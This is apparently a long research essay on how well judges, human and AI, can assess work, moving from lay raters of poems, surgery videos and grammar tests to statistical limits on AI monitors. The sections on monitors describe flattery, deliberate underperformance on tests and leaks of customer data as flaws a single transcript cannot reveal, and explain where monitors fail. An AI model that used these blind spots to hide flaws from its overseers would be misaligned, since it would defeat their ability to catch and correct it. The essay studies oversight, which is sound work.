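| Trainee primary teachers | 0.80 |
| Trainee English teachers | 0.77 |
| All 106 ordinary students | 0.72 |
| Ten ordinary students, average of 100 random draws | 0.56 |

A dozen people with some relevant background did better than a hundred without it. The kind of background mattered less than one might expect, since trainee primary teachers did about as well as students specialising in English. Correlations for random draws of ten ordinary students ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, so a researcher who used a single small panel could have got a high or very low correlation by chance.

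Effort may explain part of the difference. The ordinary students rated about 200 stories for course credit, and some were probably bored. But random carelessness would mostly have added noise, and correcting for noise only raises the full panel's correlation to about 0.77.

The same paper reports a second experiment in which a little training helped less. Fifteen professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated five mousetraps from pictures. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.96 with the psychology students' but at only 0.52 with the professionals'. On effectiveness, both groups of students largely agreed with the professionals, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. On whether a design opened up new ways of thinking about the problem, the engineering students' ratings correlated with the professionals' at 0.02.

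Kaufman and colleagues conclude that engineering has a more fixed body of knowledge than fiction and that its judges therefore need more training. Five mousetraps are too few to support that conclusion, because with five objects an observed correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about −0.67 to 0.96. The result on effectiveness is plausible, because anyone can imagine a mouse stepping on a trap, but it rests on the same five pictures.

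Training people to match experts' scores can work quickly. Kaufman and Baer describe an experiment by Dollinger and Shafran (2005), who showed five people with a background in psychology some drawings and the experts' scores for each. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. As in essay scoring, experts have to score the examples first, and nobody knows how far the training carries over to other kinds of work. Kaufman and Baer doubt that practice on poems would help anyone judge short stories.

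### Crowds that rate surgeons

Surgical trainees need feedback on their technique, but experienced surgeons have little time to watch videos. Several research groups have therefore tried paying untrained people online to rate the videos. The results were good on basic drills. In peg transfer, where a trainee moves small objects between pegs with surgical instruments, crowds consistently picked out the best and worst performers. Two studies from 2023 tested untrained raters on much harder operations.

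Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023), in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, used recordings of 15 surgeons on a simulator for robot-assisted prostate removal. Five were trainees who had never operated with a robot, five were experienced with robots but had never done this operation, and five did it regularly. Each completed three parts of the operation, giving 45 recordings, and the researchers kept the first five minutes of each.

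The lay raters were 149 volunteers from a Danish patients' association, with a median age of 65. They read an explanation of the rating form and a short introduction to the anatomy. Each then rated ten clips on five qualities, such as efficiency and the use of both hands, for a total score between 5 and 25. Two surgeons who had each performed more than 100 of these operations practised together until they agreed on how to use the form, then rated all 45 clips.

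After each clip, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes for 49% of the trainees' clips and 52% in each of the other two groups, surgeons new to the operation and surgeons who did it regularly. Their scores did not separate the groups much better. Only one of nine comparisons between pairs of groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about 37% of the time.

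The 25 volunteers with a health-care background, most of them care workers and nurses, gave scores slightly further from the surgeons' than the other volunteers did. Like the engineering students with the mousetraps, they had some related knowledge, but perhaps not the kind the task required.

The evidence is too weak to support Olsen and colleagues' conclusion that the volunteers could not tell the surgeons' skill levels apart. They tested the experts on each surgeon's combined score over all three parts of the operation, but the volunteers on each part separately, which is a noisier measure. The volunteers' averages for the three parts add up to 47.5 for the trainees, 48.3 for the surgeons new to the operation and 51.7 for those who did it regularly, which is the right order. With only five surgeons in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to judge skill. Even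 the experts could not separate the middle group from either of the others, though they did separate the trainees from the most experienced surgeons.

Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, studied real operations to remove part of the oesophagus through small incisions. They cut recordings of eight operations into 64 clips of up to ten minutes. About 31 online workers and two of nine expert surgeons rated each clip on a general form covering four qualities. The workers rated more than 330 hours of video in less than two days. The surgeons took three and a half months to rate about 72 hours of video, most of it full operations that they rated on a more detailed form.

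The crowd and the experts gave the same average score, 14.34 out of 20, but they rarely agreed about which clips were better. Their agreement on single clips was 0.18, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The experts' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's only from 12.8 to 15.6. The crowd's range was narrower partly because an average of 31 ratings varies less than an average of two. But the crowd also tended to give ordinary scores to clips that an expert panel found unusually good or bad.

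Ketel and colleagues also compared the general scores with the experts' scores on the detailed form, which covers each phase of this operation. The experts' general scores correlated with the detailed ones at 0.76 and the crowd's at 0.19. That comparison favours the experts, because the same two surgeons filled in both forms for each operation.

### Harder operations or more similar surgeons

One explanation for why crowds did well on drills and badly on these operations is that the operations are more complex. Anyone watching a peg drill can see a dropped peg, but judging an oesophagus operation requires knowing which tissue the surgeon should be cutting and what might go wrong next. Another explanation is that the performers in the drill studies differed more in skill. Olsen and colleagues point out that earlier studies often compared complete beginners with experts, and almost anyone could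 tell those apart. Ketel and colleagues recorded only fully qualified surgeons.

Under the second explanation, the correlation can drop sharply even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge's score equals the surgeon's true skill plus an error with a standard deviation of 2. If the surgeons' skill has a standard deviation of 4, the judge's scores correlate with skill at 4/√(4² + 2²), or 0.89. If the surgeons are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls to 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45. The judge's errors are the same size in both cases, but in the second they are larger relative to the differences between surgeons.

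Similarity among the surgeons cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts watched the same clips. They gave the oesophagus clips widely different scores, which at least matched their own detailed assessments. In the prostate study, the experts could distinguish the least experienced surgeons from the most experienced. So the lay raters probably made larger errors than the experts on these clips, as one would expect if complex operations are harder for lay people to follow.

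Complexity can't fully explain the results either. Olsen and colleagues cite a study by Ghani and colleagues in which online workers, after a short introduction, did identify differences in skill in recordings of real robotic prostate operations. Olsen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the expert raters in that study had no standardised training, which narrowed the gap between the experts and the crowd. To separate the explanations, researchers would need crowds to rate very different surgeons on a complex operation and very similar surgeons on a simple drill, which neither 2023 study did.

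Under either explanation, a judge that can separate beginners from experts may still be unable to rank the experts. A developer who tests an AI judge on a mix of excellent and terrible answers may repeat the mistake of the early surgical studies, especially if the model being judged rarely gives terrible answers.

### Marking a test one would have failed

Grammar questions have agreed answers, whereas poems have none and surgical skill can be scored only roughly. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) is famous for the claim that unskilled people overestimate themselves. Its third study also included a grading experiment, which used grammar questions to test whether people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging others who do it.

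The researchers gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a test of 20 questions. Each question showed a sentence with part underlined, and the students either marked that part as correct or chose one of four replacements. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter came back. Each received five other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers on each were correct.

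| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Own average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Average correlation between grades given and true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Average error per test graded, in questions | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The weaker students' errors were about twice as large, but their estimates still tended to be higher for better tests. Checking an answer in this task is hardly easier than producing it, because a grader who thinks a wrong answer is correct will mark the right one as a mistake. The students in the bottom quarter had answered more than half of the questions wrong, so a classmate's correct answers would often have looked wrong to them.

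Statisticians and psychologists have criticised the paper's more famous claim. The usual evidence for it comes from sorting people by their test scores and then comparing those same scores with their estimates. Someone who scored badly partly through bad luck will appear to have overestimated their ability, even if their estimate was sensible. An article in *The Psychologist* summarising this objection calls it "double-dipping". *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) adds that people tend to think they are better than average, which produces a large error in low scorers and a small one in high scorers.

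Neither criticism explains the grading result. The grading error is the difference between a grade and another student's score, so the grader's luck on the original test does not affect it. If anything, luck would have made the difference between the groups look smaller, because some students in the bottom quarter were average students who had been unlucky. Grading generously could increase a grader's total error, but it could not lower the correlation if it raised every grade equally.

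A simpler weakness of the grading result is that it comes from only 36 people, who graded five tests each, and the difference in correlations was only just significant at the usual 5% level. But one of the main critics' own experiments points the same way. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues gave 151 current and former university students a series of visual puzzles with two possible answers each. In the main part of the test, participants rated their confidence in each answer after giving it.

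People who were bad at the puzzles were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues separated how much information a person had about the puzzles from how well the person used it. The weaker performers had less information but used it about as efficiently as the strong performers. They were also less confident on average, as they should have been. The experiment didn't directly test how well people would grade anyone else's answers, because they judged only their own. It does suggest that a weak judge's confidence may help identify doubtful work, which could then be passed to a better judge.

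### Experts as the standard

Untrained judges did better when they were familiar with the work, when its quality varied widely, and when they could see for themselves what they were judging. Kaufman and Baer give the example of amateur astronomers who marked craters in photographs of Mars for NASA in 2001 and 2002. The average of their marks closely matched the positions that scientists found. Each amateur misplaced a crater in a slightly different direction, so averaging removed most of the error. Averaging could not remove the error in the same way for the students who rated haiku.

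The students' disagreement with the poets counts as an error only if the poets were right. In art, the experts' opinion is arguably a convention, and the students may have liked other things. Kaufman and Baer come close to accepting this when they write that a field's experts "define, through their collective wisdom, what is creative". On that view, students who disagree with poets are wrong by definition, and the correlation of 0.216 measures how little they know of the poets' convention. *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries's critical review of the rating method, likewise describes the method as accepting that judgements of creativity are subjective.

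Experts do not always share a convention, either. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Hickey (2001) of music composed by children. Three composers could not agree about the pieces, so Hickey could not use their ratings. Music teachers and theorists did agree with one another. So did two groups of children, in second and seventh grade, but their ratings were unrelated to the adults' ratings.

The right judge may then depend on what the ratings are for. Kaufman and colleagues note that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales might do better to ask ordinary viewers than critics. Similarly, a company that wants a chatbot to write poems its customers enjoy has little reason to prefer the judgement of ten published poets.

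This defence of lay judgement is much weaker for surgery, where a patient can be harmed whatever anyone thinks of the surgeon's technique. Ketel and colleagues compared ratings with how much blood each patient lost. The experts' scores had a correlation of −0.81 with blood loss, so operations they rated highly tended to have much less bleeding, while the crowd's correlation was −0.39. The comparison covered only eight operations, and the experts may have lowered their scores because they saw bleeding in the clips, but even then they were responding to something that mattered to the patient.

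The defence also fails for the grammar test. Standard English is itself a convention, but the students in the bottom quarter were trying to apply the same rules as everyone else, and they often did not know those rules.

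## The limit set by what the judge is shown

A machine judge that sees only part of what the overseen model did can lack the information it needs, however capable it is. Similarly, a marker who knew the rules of grammar would have made fewer mistakes than the weaker students did on the same tests, but could not have graded answers on a missing page. A short calculation gives the best accuracy that any judge could reach from a given view, which helps to separate failures that a more capable judge could fix from those it could not.

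### A bound for judges of any ability

Let x stand for everything the judge sees about one output, such as the text of an answer or a log of an agent's actions. Let P<sub>good</sub> be the distribution of x among good outputs and P<sub>bad</sub> its distribution among bad ones. A judge that answers yes or no has some set F of values of x that it flags. Its catch rate is P<sub>bad</sub>(F), the probability that a bad output falls in F, and its false alarm rate is P<sub>good</sub>(F). Its balanced accuracy (BA) is therefore

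BA = ½[P<sub>bad</sub>(F) + 1 − P<sub>good</sub>(F)] = ½ + ½[P<sub>bad</sub>(F) − P<sub>good</sub>(F)].

The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two distributions is the largest value that P<sub>bad</sub>(F) − P<sub>good</sub>(F) can take for any set F. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since no choice of F can make the difference larger than TV,

BA ≤ ½ + ½·TV.

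A judge reaches this bound if it flags exactly the values of x that are more common among bad outputs than among good ones. Flagging any other value would raise the false alarm rate at least as much as the catch rate, and failing to flag one of the right values would lower the catch rate more than the false alarm rate. Deciding some cases at random doesn't help, because the judge's balanced accuracy is then an average of the balanced accuracies of several fixed rules.

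Suppose a monitor sees only one line about whether a coding agent's tests passed. For good work, the line reads "all passed" 80% of the time, "some failed" 5% and "not run" 15%. For bad work, the figures are 50%, 20% and 30%. The best rule flags "some failed" and "not run", which catches 50% of the bad work and wrongly flags 20% of the good work. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.3, so no monitor can exceed 65% balanced accuracy from that line alone.

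This is a classical result. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives the minimum average error of any test that chooses between two hypotheses as ½(1 − TV). The same minimum applies to a small classifier, a frontier model that reasons for an hour, and a panel of a thousand experts, as long as they work from x alone. A summary of x can't lower this minimum, because anyone who has x could write the summary and apply the same rule to it.

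The bound also means that the catch rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 1%, even an ideal judge catches at most 31% of bad outputs.

For many tasks, the bound does not limit the judge's accuracy. A maths problem and a proposed answer together determine whether the answer is correct, so correct and incorrect cases never look identical, TV is 1, and the limit is 100%. A verifier's mistakes on such problems come from a lack of ability or effort rather than a lack of information, and experiments find that verifiers' own ability matters.

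### How subtle a flaw can be

The bound gives a precise meaning to "subtle flaw". A flaw is subtle, for a given view, if outputs with it look much like outputs without it.

Suppose a monitor's only clue is how long an agent spent on a task, because agents that skip required checks tend to finish sooner. Suppose also that the times for careful and careless work are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that their averages are d standard deviations apart. The best cutoff is halfway between the averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. Careful and careless work each fall on the correct side of the cutoff with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore Φ(d/2). *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) uses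 the equivalent formula TV = 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

| Difference d | TV | Best balanced accuracy | Best catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 98% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 84% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 60% | 3% |

The last column falls much faster than the balanced accuracy. At d = 1, an ideal judge does clearly better than chance, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would catch fewer than one in ten bad outputs.

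More cues can make up for each one being subtle, but only if they are independent, since rereading the same cue adds no information. The combined difference between good and bad outputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each cue, so four independent cues with d = 0.5 are as informative as one cue with d = 1.

If the difference on every cue halves, the judge needs four times as many cues to do as well as before. Hait proves a related limit on distinguishing negligible effects from meaningful ones in scientific data. If the threshold for a meaningful effect shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, no method does better in the long run than always giving the same verdict. By the same reasoning, if a model's flaws become subtle faster than its judges gain evidence, even ideal judges' accuracy will fall towards chance.

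### Flaws that a single transcript cannot show

The total variation distance (TV) is sometimes exactly zero. For example, if a user mentions believing a true claim, an honest model and one that flatters every user would write the same reply agreeing with it. To tell which kind of model wrote the reply, someone has to run the model again with a user who doubts the claim.

Computer scientists call requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) defines them as requirements that relate multiple executions of a system. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) argues that several properties safety monitors look for are hyperproperties, including flattery, deliberate underperformance on tests and leaks of one customer's data to another. Xu then measured how close language models come to the bound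 on leaks.

The test covered 40 kinds of personal information, such as delivery addresses and blood types. In each session, a user asked an assistant for one of their own details. The assistant gave the user's own value in clean sessions and the value of another customer of the same service in leaks. The monitor read the exchange and had to approve or block it.

Each kind of information had a list of four interchangeable values. Xu drew two of them at random and flipped a coin to decide which was the user's and which was the other customer's. Every value was therefore as likely to appear in a clean session as in a leak, so TV was zero. To make some leaks visible, Xu took the leaked value from a different list with probability λ, so that the assistant might say "your delivery address is O+". The lists didn't overlap, so TV was exactly λ. A 20-line program that blocked any value missing from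 the requested list reached the bound at every λ.

Nine language models scored about 50% at λ = 0, which is the best any judge could do. At λ = 1, where every leak was a value of the wrong type, the program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Several of the more capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify a session, they did so in only 12.6% of the undecidable cases. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions.

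### Three parts of a judge's shortfall

Xu divides the gap between a judge's balanced accuracy and 100% into three parts. Let TV<sub>H</sub> be the largest difference between catch rate and false alarm rate that a certain kind of judge could achieve using only rules it has the knowledge to apply. Then

1 − BA = (½ − ½·TV) + ½(TV − TV<sub>H</sub>) + (½ + ½·TV<sub>H</sub> − BA).

Every judge loses ½ − ½·TV because the view doesn't contain the information. This kind of judge loses a further ½(TV − TV<sub>H</sub>) because it lacks a fact it needs to read the signal. The rest of the loss comes from information that the judge knew enough to read but didn't use.

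A control experiment shows why the missing knowledge needs its own term. Xu had every leak show one particular address from the requested list, and clean sessions never showed that address. TV was again 1, so a judge that knew which address to look for would have scored 100%. But general knowledge of addresses doesn't reveal which one Xu picked, and the models averaged 49.8%.

| Value shown in a leak | No judge could see | Judge does not know | Judge failed to use |
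|---|---|---|---|
| Random value from the requested list | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| Value of the wrong type | 0 | 0 | 39 points |
| One secretly chosen value from the requested list | 0 | 50 points | about 0 |

The 39-point figure rests on the safe assumption that any language model knows a blood type isn't an address. On harder material, it is less clear whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. If a small model overlooks an error in a long proof, a researcher could give either explanation, depending on which rules they believe such a model could follow.

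To find out why the models made so little use of the signal, Xu added an instruction to check whether the stated value was of the right kind for the requested field, and to block it if not. Among the seven models tested with and without the instruction, the average at λ = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to the bound. At λ = 0 the instruction had almost no effect (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as the bound requires. Xu has no explanation for the remaining 16.2 points at λ = 1.

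### Imagining a second run and executing one

A second run can reveal a leak that doesn't show in a single transcript. The operator repeats the user's request after changing only the other customer's data. If the reply changes, it depended on data that should have had no effect on it. Xu tested whether models could detect leaks when given both runs, and whether they could do so from the first run alone by imagining the second.

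| What the monitor had | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Under the rule, the monitor was to block if the two values differed and approve if they matched. The last row covers six models, and the others cover all nine. One model scored 49% when it was shown the true value but not given the rule, so the right evidence alone was not enough.

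Monitors that imagined the second run predicted its value correctly only 1.2% of the time. They mostly repeated the value they had already seen and approved the session. When they invented a different value, they usually ignored the rule and still approved. Better predictions would not have helped, because a model works out an imagined run from the first transcript. The imagined run therefore adds no information, and at a TV of zero the bound guarantees chance performance. The models' gain from executed runs once they had a rule is more informative.

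Comparing two runs can miss a leak by chance. In another test, Xu drew the other customer's value at random for each run. With four possible values, the leaked value is the same in all k runs with probability 4<sup>1−k</sup>, and the comparison then can't reveal the leak. With two runs this happens 25% of the time, so the ideal catch rate is 75% and the ideal balanced accuracy is 87.5%. With four runs, the ideal balanced accuracy is 99.2%. Monitors that compared only the stated values came close to both ideals, scoring 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

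The operator also has to decide what to compare. Xu added to each reply a second detail that might leak instead of the requested one. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks in the added one. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the added detail, but they also blocked 75.7% of clean sessions because the assistant's wording changed harmlessly between runs.

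Xu derives a formula for this trade-off. If a leak appears in one of the compared details with probability P, and those details all stay the same between two clean runs with probability β, the balanced accuracy is ½(1 + P·β). Suppose a reply has ten details, each equally likely to carry the leak and each with a 10% chance of changing harmlessly. Comparing all ten makes P equal to 1 and β equal to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, so the balanced accuracy is 67%. Comparing fewer does no better. If the reply has 20 such details, the balanced accuracy is at most 59%, however many are compared. An operator can raise it by reducing harmless variation, for instance by comparing the meaning of each detail instead of its wording.

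### How far the result reaches

According to the subtitle of Xu's paper, something other than capability explains what monitors miss, and the nine models showed no clear link between capability and the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). With only nine models, though, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of capability. Xu acknowledges this and, after seeing the results of the added instruction, withdrew an earlier claim that the gap was independent of capability.

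That instruction can be interpreted another way. The monitors were originally asked only whether a session was safe to release, so one that noticed a blood type in place of an address could reasonably have taken it for a harmless bug. The added instruction identified such a value as coming from another customer. Thinking of the right check without help may also be part of a judge's ability, in which case naming the check supplied some of the ability that the models lacked.

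The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also old by the time the paper appeared in 2026. Xu limited their replies to 40 tokens when they only had to give a verdict, which left almost no room to reason first. Newer models that reason at length might well detect a blood type in an address field unprompted, but they could not do better at λ = 0.

The leaks are artificial, but Xu repeated parts of the experiment in other settings. In traces from a real server bug, balanced accuracy again rose from about 50% with one transcript to more than 90% with two runs and the rule. With flattery, the models again performed at chance when shown one transcript. Two runs and a rule raised the average to 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). In long conversations, two of seven models lost up to 39 points as the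 number of turns grew from 2 to 64. The limit on a single transcript therefore carries over between settings, but an operator would have to test whether two runs and a rule help for each model and each kind of flaw.

### Two judges that approved a flawed test

An earlier version of Xu's benchmark used hand-written pairs of values. Two frontier language models checked all 40 pairs, and both judged that the values in every pair were plausible and that a single transcript could not reveal the leak. They were wrong, because among the 28 pairs with a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one in 25. If the order had been random, an imbalance that large would have occurred about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking values that seemed high, without being able to recognize a leak.

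Once Xu replaced the pairs with random draws, three findings no longer held. A model that had seemed unable to benefit from help reached 79%. Reasoning, which had appeared to make monitors worse, now made them better. Models given the user's true stored value but no comparison rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because some of their earlier success had come from the size of the numbers.

Each pair probably looked fine by itself, and the bias appeared only when Xu counted across pairs. The two judges' agreement didn't reveal the bias, since both missed it. Xu concludes that researchers should use a method like the coin flip to prove that a transcript lacks the answer, instead of asking a model whether it seems to.

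### Newer models on realistic work

In more recent experiments, access to evidence also matters a great deal, but the judge's ability matters more than it did in the earlier ones. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had eight current models judge an AI assistant's work against 2,586 checklist items that people had already marked, using several methods that gave the judges different access to the evidence. Autorubric reads only the assistant's final reply, while Sauron, the researchers' own system, can also search the log of the assistant's actions and the files the assistant left behind.

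All eight models had an F1 between 0.64 and 0.70 with Autorubric, which shows the judge only the reply, and between 0.91 and 0.96 with Sauron, which shows it the full evidence. The cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.91 with Sauron, far higher than any of the others scored with Autorubric. Sauron also follows a more careful procedure, but in a separate test, removing only its access to the log lowered its F1 by 0.15, while removing its check of each factual claim lowered it by 0.03.

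Model strength still made a difference. When both models used Sauron, GPT-5.6 Luna disagreed with the human marks on 131 items, while the much more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed on 65. An operator who switched from Sol to Luna would get twice as many errors, even though the gap in F1 looks small.

Sanayei and colleagues also edited records of the assistant's work to insert faults, and scored each judge by its catch rate minus its false alarm rate. Autorubric's score rose from −0.17 to 0.71 when it could read the log. But even with the log, it scored −0.94 on one type of fault, in which the researchers changed a saved value but not the log. Autorubric was shown the same thing in the faulty and clean cases, so a judge forced to answer yes or no would have scored about 0. Autorubric probably scored so much lower because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as a missed fault in the faulty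 cases and a false alarm in the clean ones, although refusing was the sensible response.

On harder tasks, seeing the evidence often isn't enough. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked monitors to find important decisions hidden in software projects. In one task, the researchers had deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text didn't specify. In another, they had changed what the code did in ways that its existing tests didn't catch. A third used records of real sessions with coding agents, and the monitor had to identify a decision that the user later objected to.

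The researchers then traced the failures of three monitors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The monitor had been shown the relevant evidence in roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the tasks with deleted requirements and altered code, and in every failure in the task with real sessions. Some of the failures with real sessions may have been unavoidable, because a record of an agent's work doesn't always show what its user will dislike. This doesn't explain the failures with altered code, because the documentation stated the correct behaviour. With the same method for selecting evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to locate 221 of 500 alterations, while GLM-5.3 failed to locate only 111.

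## Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Experiments show that a strong model's wrong answers are much harder to recognise than a weak model's. Even a judge that has all the evidence can miss a mistake because it cannot follow the model's work. The main reason to expect weak judges to manage anyway is that, for some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding one.

### Problems with a cheap check

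Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that the two 1,000-digit prime factors of a number can be checked in a split second but are practically impossible to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives as other examples Sudoku, crosswords and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but anyone can quickly try out.

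Other problems become easy to check only if the solver supplies extra information, which mathematicians call a *certificate*. Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake, and every tray earns the same profit. Its flour and oven time impose the limits x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 7. A solver claims that the best plan is x = 2 and y = 1, which makes three trays in all. The judge can substitute these numbers to confirm that the plan is possible, but not that it is the best. If the solver also supplies the numbers 2/5 and 1/5, the judge can multiply the first limit by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, then add them to get x + y ≤ 3. This proves that no plan can make more than three trays, and the judge doesn't need to know how to find the best plan or the certificate.

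A formal proof is also a certificate. A proof checker tests each step against fixed rules, so it rejects an invalid proof however capable the prover is. *Odds Law* (2026) describes this kind of robustness with two rates. Let β be the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers, and α† the highest rate at which any model could get wrong answers accepted. The verifier is robust if β/α† stays above some fixed number greater than 1. Proof checkers meet this condition, but learned judges often don't.

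Wei's website is a less convincing example. Clicking around a site for a few minutes can show that it works in ordinary use, but not that it is secure. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and it may fail on only one of them. Anyone given that input can confirm the flaw, but a judge without it may have no quick way to tell whether the program is correct.

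### Questions that need the same knowledge to check

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems to find which tasks benefit from a verifier. It measured *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on common-sense questions, social science and graduate-level science. To check a factual answer, a judge usually has to know the fact.

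Matrix multiplication also had smaller gains, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product, but one exists. To check whether A·B = C, a judge can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. Each trial exposes a wrong product at least half the time, but the shortcut helps only if the judge knows it and uses it.

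Zhou and colleagues found that language models acting as verifiers tend to solve the problem again and compare answers, which is often not the easiest way to check. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. A trusted reference answer would prevent many of these errors, but a judge that has to solve the problem loses most of the advantage of checking.

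### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues tested how a verifier's accuracy depends on the model that wrote the answers. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, with 64 attempts at each. All 15 models then acted as verifiers. For each problem, a verifier judged eight answers from each of the 15 models, with half of the eight correct where possible.

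Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison of catch rates might not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the problem. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues compared catch rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per model for each problem and repeated the draw eight times.

In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is smaller than the verifier (32 billion parameters against 72 billion) but newer and better at mathematics. Nearly all the verifiers caught a smaller share of the wrong answers from stronger models, and this held in all three subjects. The share of correct answers that verifiers accepted was already high and rose slightly as the answering models improved.

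The verifier sees everything it needs in mathematics, so a lack of information cannot explain the drop in catch rates there. It is unclear whether the drop comes from the gap in capability between the verifier and the overseen model or from the overseen model's strength alone, because strong verifiers' catch rates fell too. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to vary the judge and the gap independently, as researchers have done with judges that provide training rewards.

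### Slips disappear and coherent mistakes remain

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes that models make. Weak models contradict themselves or get simple sums wrong, which a verifier can notice. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from the mistaken premise, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer.

A simple equation shows the difference. Asked how many numbers satisfy x² = 5x, a weak solver might answer two, 0 and 6. The judge can substitute 6 and see that it fails. A more careful solver might divide both sides by x, get x = 5, confirm it by substitution, and conclude that there is one solution. The calculation and the check are both correct, but dividing by x lost the solution x = 0, so the judge has to notice that a solution is missing to catch the mistake.

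To test the explanation on a larger scale, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as the answering models grew stronger. But GPT-4.1-mini may also miss more contradictions when a strong model's writing is fluent, in which case the true decline would be smaller than measured.

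Strong models may also correct their own obvious errors before a verifier checks their solutions, which would leave fewer for the verifier to find. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

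A verifier's catch rate can fall sharply even if it gets no worse at catching any particular kind of mistake. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of slips and 20% of deep mistakes. A weak model makes 40 slips and 10 deep mistakes in 100 answers, so the verifier catches 34 of the 50, or 68%. A stronger model makes the same 10 deep mistakes but no slips, so the verifier catches 2 of the 10, or 20%. The number of missed mistakes still falls, from 16 to 8, despite the lower catch rate.

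### Cleaner results from a filter that does less

The two catch rates in mathematics show how the drop affects someone who uses a verifier as a filter. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, the weaker model gets 50% right and the stronger one 90%, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 500 | 100 |
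| Catch rate | 68% | 17% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 160 | 83 |
| Correct answers accepted | 475 | 855 |
| Errors among accepted answers | 25% | 9% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 340 | 17 |
| Correct answers rejected | 25 | 45 |

The verifier cuts the weaker model's errors from 50% to about 25%. It cuts the stronger model's errors only from 10% to about 9%, and most of the answers it rejects from that model are correct. After upgrading to the stronger model, an operator could switch the verifier off without much effect, because nearly all of the improvement comes from the new model. An operator who looks only at the accepted answers may miss this and conclude that the whole system is working better, because errors among those answers fall from 25% to 9%.

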